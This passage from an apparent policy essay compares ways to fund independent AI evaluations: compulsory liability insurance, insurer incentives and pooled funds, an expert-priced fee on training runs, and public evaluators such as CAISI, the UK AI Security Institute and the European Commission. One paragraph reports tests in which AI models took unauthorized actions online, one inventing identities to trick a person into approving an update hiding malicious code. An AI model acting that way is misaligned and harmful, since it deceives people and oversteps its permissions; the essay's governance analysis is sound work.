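Neither the bill nor the Illinois act defines how thorough an audit has to be. King calls the yearly compliance audit lightweight and compares it to a teacher checking that an essay is complete and on topic. He also points out that a company with little revenue could spend more than $10 billion on development and still avoid the IVO requirement. He suggests applying the requirement to companies that pass either the revenue or the spending threshold. That would close the gap but increase demand for evaluators, who are already scarce.

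## Proposals to make insurers or governments the buyer

An insurer that covers damage caused by an AI developer needs to know how likely that damage is, and so does an official who can restrict a dangerous model. The banks that paid for independent research under the settlement had no comparable need for it, and few of their customers read it. If insurers or governments bought AI evaluations, the results would at least go to someone with a use for them.

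### How compulsory insurance would work

Weil, who compared licensed verifiers to credit-rating agencies, wants Congress to make leading AI developers carry liability insurance, which pays people the developer harms. His plan has four steps:

1. Congress sets the minimum cover a developer must carry, and regulators check that insurers can pay their claims.
2. The insurer assesses the developer before setting a price, using its own specialists or an outside evaluator. If the price is too low, the insurer loses money on claims. If it is too high, the developer goes to a competitor.
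3. The insurer's money stays at risk until the policy ends, so it keeps monitoring the developer and can make continued cover depend on repairs.
4. Each policy covers the whole company, usually for a year. A big change, such as a major training run or a decision to let anyone download a model, leads the insurer to reassess the risk.

Weil thinks the government could run this system without AI expertise, because no official would have to decide which models are safe. Developers would get no legal immunity. The insurer's capital would add to what victims could collect. A company can't pay damages greater than its own value, so the threat of a larger judgment does little to make it more careful.

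Insurance covers only harm that a court would hold the developer responsible for. If victims rarely win in court, insurers have few claims to pay and little reason to care about safety. In October 2026, Representative Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

An insurer can also save money by weakening victims' claims instead of preventing harm. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, because a written record could help victims prove negligence. An AI insurer might not want evaluations written down for the same reason. Trout, who works for the AI Underwriting Company but did this research before joining it, recommends disclosure rules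 and liability that doesn't depend on proving negligence.

### What an evaluation is worth to an insurer

Suppose a one-year policy pays up to $500 million. The insurer believes half of developers are careful, with a 1 percent chance of a full claim, and half are careless, with a 5 percent chance. It sets premiums at expected claims plus 20 percent for its costs and profit.

| What the insurer knows | Chance of a claim | Expected claims | Premium |
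|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluation | 3% | $15 million | $18 million |
| Evaluation shows a careful developer | 1% | $5 million | $6 million |
| Evaluation shows a careless developer | 5% | $25 million | $30 million |

A careful developer would save $12 million by giving an evaluator access. A ten-person team would cost about $4.6 million for a year, so the evaluation would be worthwhile whoever paid for it. Since careful developers would have a reason to agree, an insurer could assume that those who refused were careless and charge them $30 million.

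If a lenient evaluator passed a careless developer, the insurer would collect $6 million a year and expect to pay out $25 million. The average loss of $19 million a year would give it a strong reason to check the evaluator's work. Under the settlement, by contrast, no bank lost money when a research firm wrote a poor report.

### Underwriters Laboratories and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety

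Fire insurers backed the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which began in 1894 and became Underwriters Laboratories. They wanted honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Weil argues, plausibly, that the laboratory earned its authority while it answered to insurers, and that manufacturers only later started paying for its tests. But fires were common, and each was small compared with the insurers' combined capital. Insurers could learn from experience whether the tests were any good. AI insurers would have few claims to learn from, especially for the worst harms.

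Car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs, sponsored the paper. Weil points out that the institute also rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, who have no say in which car a driver buys. Insurers care about pedestrian safety because they pay for those injuries.

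The insurers that fund the institute sell to drivers, so they don't lose a manufacturer's business when the institute rates its car harshly. Under Weil's plan, an AI developer would be both the insurer's client and the company being evaluated, and could look for a more lenient insurer. The institute is closer to a pooled fund that insurers pay into. AI insurers could copy it by jointly paying for one laboratory and using its results to set their prices.

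Cyber insurance is a more discouraging precedent. According to CSIS, a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz (University of Minnesota) and Josephine Wolff (Tufts) found that insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on their clients' security. Insurers set shallow requirements and often reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance the attackers. Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan clients' systems continuously and to insist on basic protections. If he is right, insurers' incentive to reduce claims does eventually improve security, but the market took about 20 years to mature.

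### Losses larger than an insurer can pay

Now suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the policy pays at most $500 million, so the insurer's expected payment is $500,000 a year. If an evaluation led to repairs that halved the risk, the public would avoid $500 million a year in expected harm. The insurer would save only $250,000 a year, so it would not spend $4.6 million on the evaluation.

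If a higher limit put $20 billion at stake, an insurer would save $10 million from the same repairs. That would justify the evaluation, but it is only 2 percent of the public's benefit.

Weil accepts that, for extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He still thinks insurance would reduce those risks, because precautions against ordinary harms often prevent extreme ones too. Better containment during tests, for example, would make both an ordinary break-in and a much worse escape less likely.

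Trout is more optimistic about insurers' ability to judge rare disasters. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers had estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly the right order of magnitude. A government report at the time put the rate at one per 20,000. This is good evidence that insurers can estimate an unfamiliar risk when they know they are covering it, but it doesn't show that they would pay to prevent losses above their coverage limits.

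### Whether anyone would sell the insurance

CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI risk from business policies, and that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because of an accusation alone.

The retreat is somewhat smaller than these filings suggest. Insurers can choose whether to use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Most of the filings also concern businesses that use AI, not the companies that develop it. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars whom CSIS cites, expect the worries to prove exaggerated because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market is forming.

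But developers have trouble buying enough cover too. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million, less than a third of the property damage that counts as a catastrophe under the Illinois act. Specialist AI insurers offer other businesses at most $25 million to $50 million each. Insurers can't see how their clients use AI, and one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of clients at once, whereas insurance depends on most clients not having losses in the same year.

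Compulsory insurance would create demand for coverage but would not guarantee that insurers offer it. Developers might insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered this. A captive could satisfy a carelessly written law without any outside judgment of the developer's risks, so Congress would have to prohibit or limit captives.

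Trout would prefer a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the developers own together, like the one nuclear operators have. No single developer would control it, but the few companies being evaluated would jointly own the insurer that buys the evaluations. If developers didn't form a mutual, he suggests the government could require insurers to offer coverage through a joint company.

### Weil's answers

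Weil proposes requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments and holding them liable for false ones. Officials and the public could then read what the insurers had learned. Proving an assessment false would be difficult, though, when reasonable experts disagree about a small probability.

He would also make every leading developer help pay for a catastrophe that any of them caused. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does this for nuclear reactors. CSIS describes an AI version from an industry report, with about $500 million of private insurance, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and government money above that. A $20 billion pool shared by five developers would cost each of them up to $4 billion. Each would have a strong reason to want its competitors' models tested, although all five might also prefer to keep a bad result quiet.

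For still larger losses, Weil suggests a public backstop like the US terrorism insurance program, which caps total payouts at $100 billion a year. The industry report warns that this program acts as a subsidy and has encouraged risk-taking. CSIS therefore wants private money to run out before public money is available. This would preserve the insurer's incentive to evaluate developers, though the public would still bear the largest losses.

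Weil's last proposal is to let courts award punitive damages after near misses, so that a developer pays for the disaster it almost caused. This would work even when no insurer could cover the disaster, but courts would have to guess how close the developer came to causing it.

### A fee priced by experts

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout objected that Weil's near-miss damages were legally unprecedented and too vague a signal to change developers' behavior. He proposed that the government insure developers and charge them a compulsory fee for every training run above a certain size, with higher fees for riskier runs. Nuclear operators had paid the government a similar fee, but it was based only on a plant's power output, so operating more safely didn't lower it.

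Trout would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers, and would use a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum to reward honesty. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 40 percent of experts say a training run has more than a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, but on average they predicted that 25 percent would say so. Each "yes" answer then scores the natural logarithm of 40/25, about 0.47, and each "no" answer scores the natural logarithm of 60/75, about -0.22. An expert who believes "yes" usually does best by saying so, provided most others are honest. To stop developers from understating their own risks, the government could leave out a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee.

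Developers would contribute to safety research projects they found useful, and the government would top up each project according to how many developers backed it. Each project's total funding would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that received $4 million from one developer would get nothing from the government, while a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would get $12 million from the government, for a total of $16 million.

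Trout's fee is an early form of levy on developers, but it would pay for research and surveys, not evaluations. Giving part of the revenue to evaluators would address the plan's main weakness, which is that a survey can't produce information nobody has. METR's researchers had unusually deep access to Anthropic and were still very uncertain about what they found, so experts who had seen less would mostly be guessing.

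### How public evaluators are funded

Three public bodies already evaluate advanced models or have the power to do so. They rely on public money, and none appears to charge developers for evaluations.

| Public body | Funding | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | $10 million a year | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | £60 million a year to 2029/30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Cooperation with developers |
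| European Commission | EU budget | Legal power to demand access |

By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Hatheway, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026). A June executive order added a separate voluntary process, in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to models with advanced hacking abilities before trusted partners get them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it.

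Britain's AI Security Institute is funded by its parent department, DSIT, whose plans show a small fall in the institute's budget from £66 million in 2025/26. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the extra £120 million, which is twice the planned yearly budget. The institute also gives more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers, so it is a buyer of safety research as well as a tester.

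The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models or appoint outside experts to do so. It can restrict a model's sale and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article on evaluations sets no fee for developers.

### Whether government should do the testing itself

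OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that CAISI test the most capable models before release and certify private assessors. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) questions the need for private assessors. Governments usually rely on them when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, as with the cloud services that federal agencies use. Khan argues that because there are only about five leading AI developers, a government team might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. It could also work more easily with classified information on weapons and cyberattacks. She accepts that a mixed system may make sense as the number of models grows.

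The British institute's reporting is some evidence that a public body will publish unwelcome results. In August 2026 it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to CSIS. In one run, a model invented identities to trick a person into approving a software update that hid malicious code.

CAISI is much smaller. Its $10 million would pay for about 22 people at AVERI's budgeted cost per person, while Anthropic expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its work with Accenture. The $100 million a year in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have paid for about 215 people.

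Money alone might not get the government skilled testers, because the people who know how to test AI models mostly work for the companies that build them, and government pays less. Khan warns that faster hiring rules wouldn't close the pay gap, and that hiring from the companies would require rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods. She also criticizes OpenAI's proposal to let a developer release its model if CAISI misses a deadline, because an overloaded evaluator would then have the same effect as no evaluator. She suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead.

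CAISI's recent history makes political pressure the most serious objection. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A new director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the replacement resigned a few months later. The Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) says that CAISI has stopped publishing its research and that staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior officials to the White House.

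Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more money and influence. Even if they do, outsiders can't check unpublished findings. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House hadn't released its August framework for voluntary model testing by September.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. The centers have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money, though they do depend on the agencies that sponsor them. Hatheway would rather have both government and donors fund a network of university and nonprofit laboratories, which would make it harder for any one funder to silence them.

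### Choice, readers, rewards and duration

An insurer would choose its own evaluator, but the developer would choose the insurer and could still pick a lenient one. A lenient insurer would, however, pay for its mistakes up to the limit of its cover. A developer can't choose its government, but it can refuse to take part in a voluntary agreement. The European Commission's legal powers largely remove that option.

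Underwriters would read an evaluation closely because they have to set a price, but without Weil's disclosure rule they might be its only readers. Officials also have decisions to make, and the Commission can act on a bad result, but CAISI's staff can't block a release.

Insurers that check carefully eventually pay out less in claims, but one that skipped its checks could look more successful for years, until a large claim arrived. Staff at a public evaluator have no financial reason to please a developer, but they also don't lose money when they are wrong, so governments would need another way to test their skill, such as planting defects for them to find.

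Neither source of money has a fixed end date like the settlement's, but either could shrink suddenly. Insurers lost $32.5 billion in the September 11, 2001 attacks and then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it, Trout notes. AI insurers might do the same after a disaster, when evaluations would be most needed. Politicians can cut a public evaluator's budget because they dislike its findings. A levy set by law would give the evaluator steadier funding, but wouldn't have protected CAISI's directors or its right to publish.
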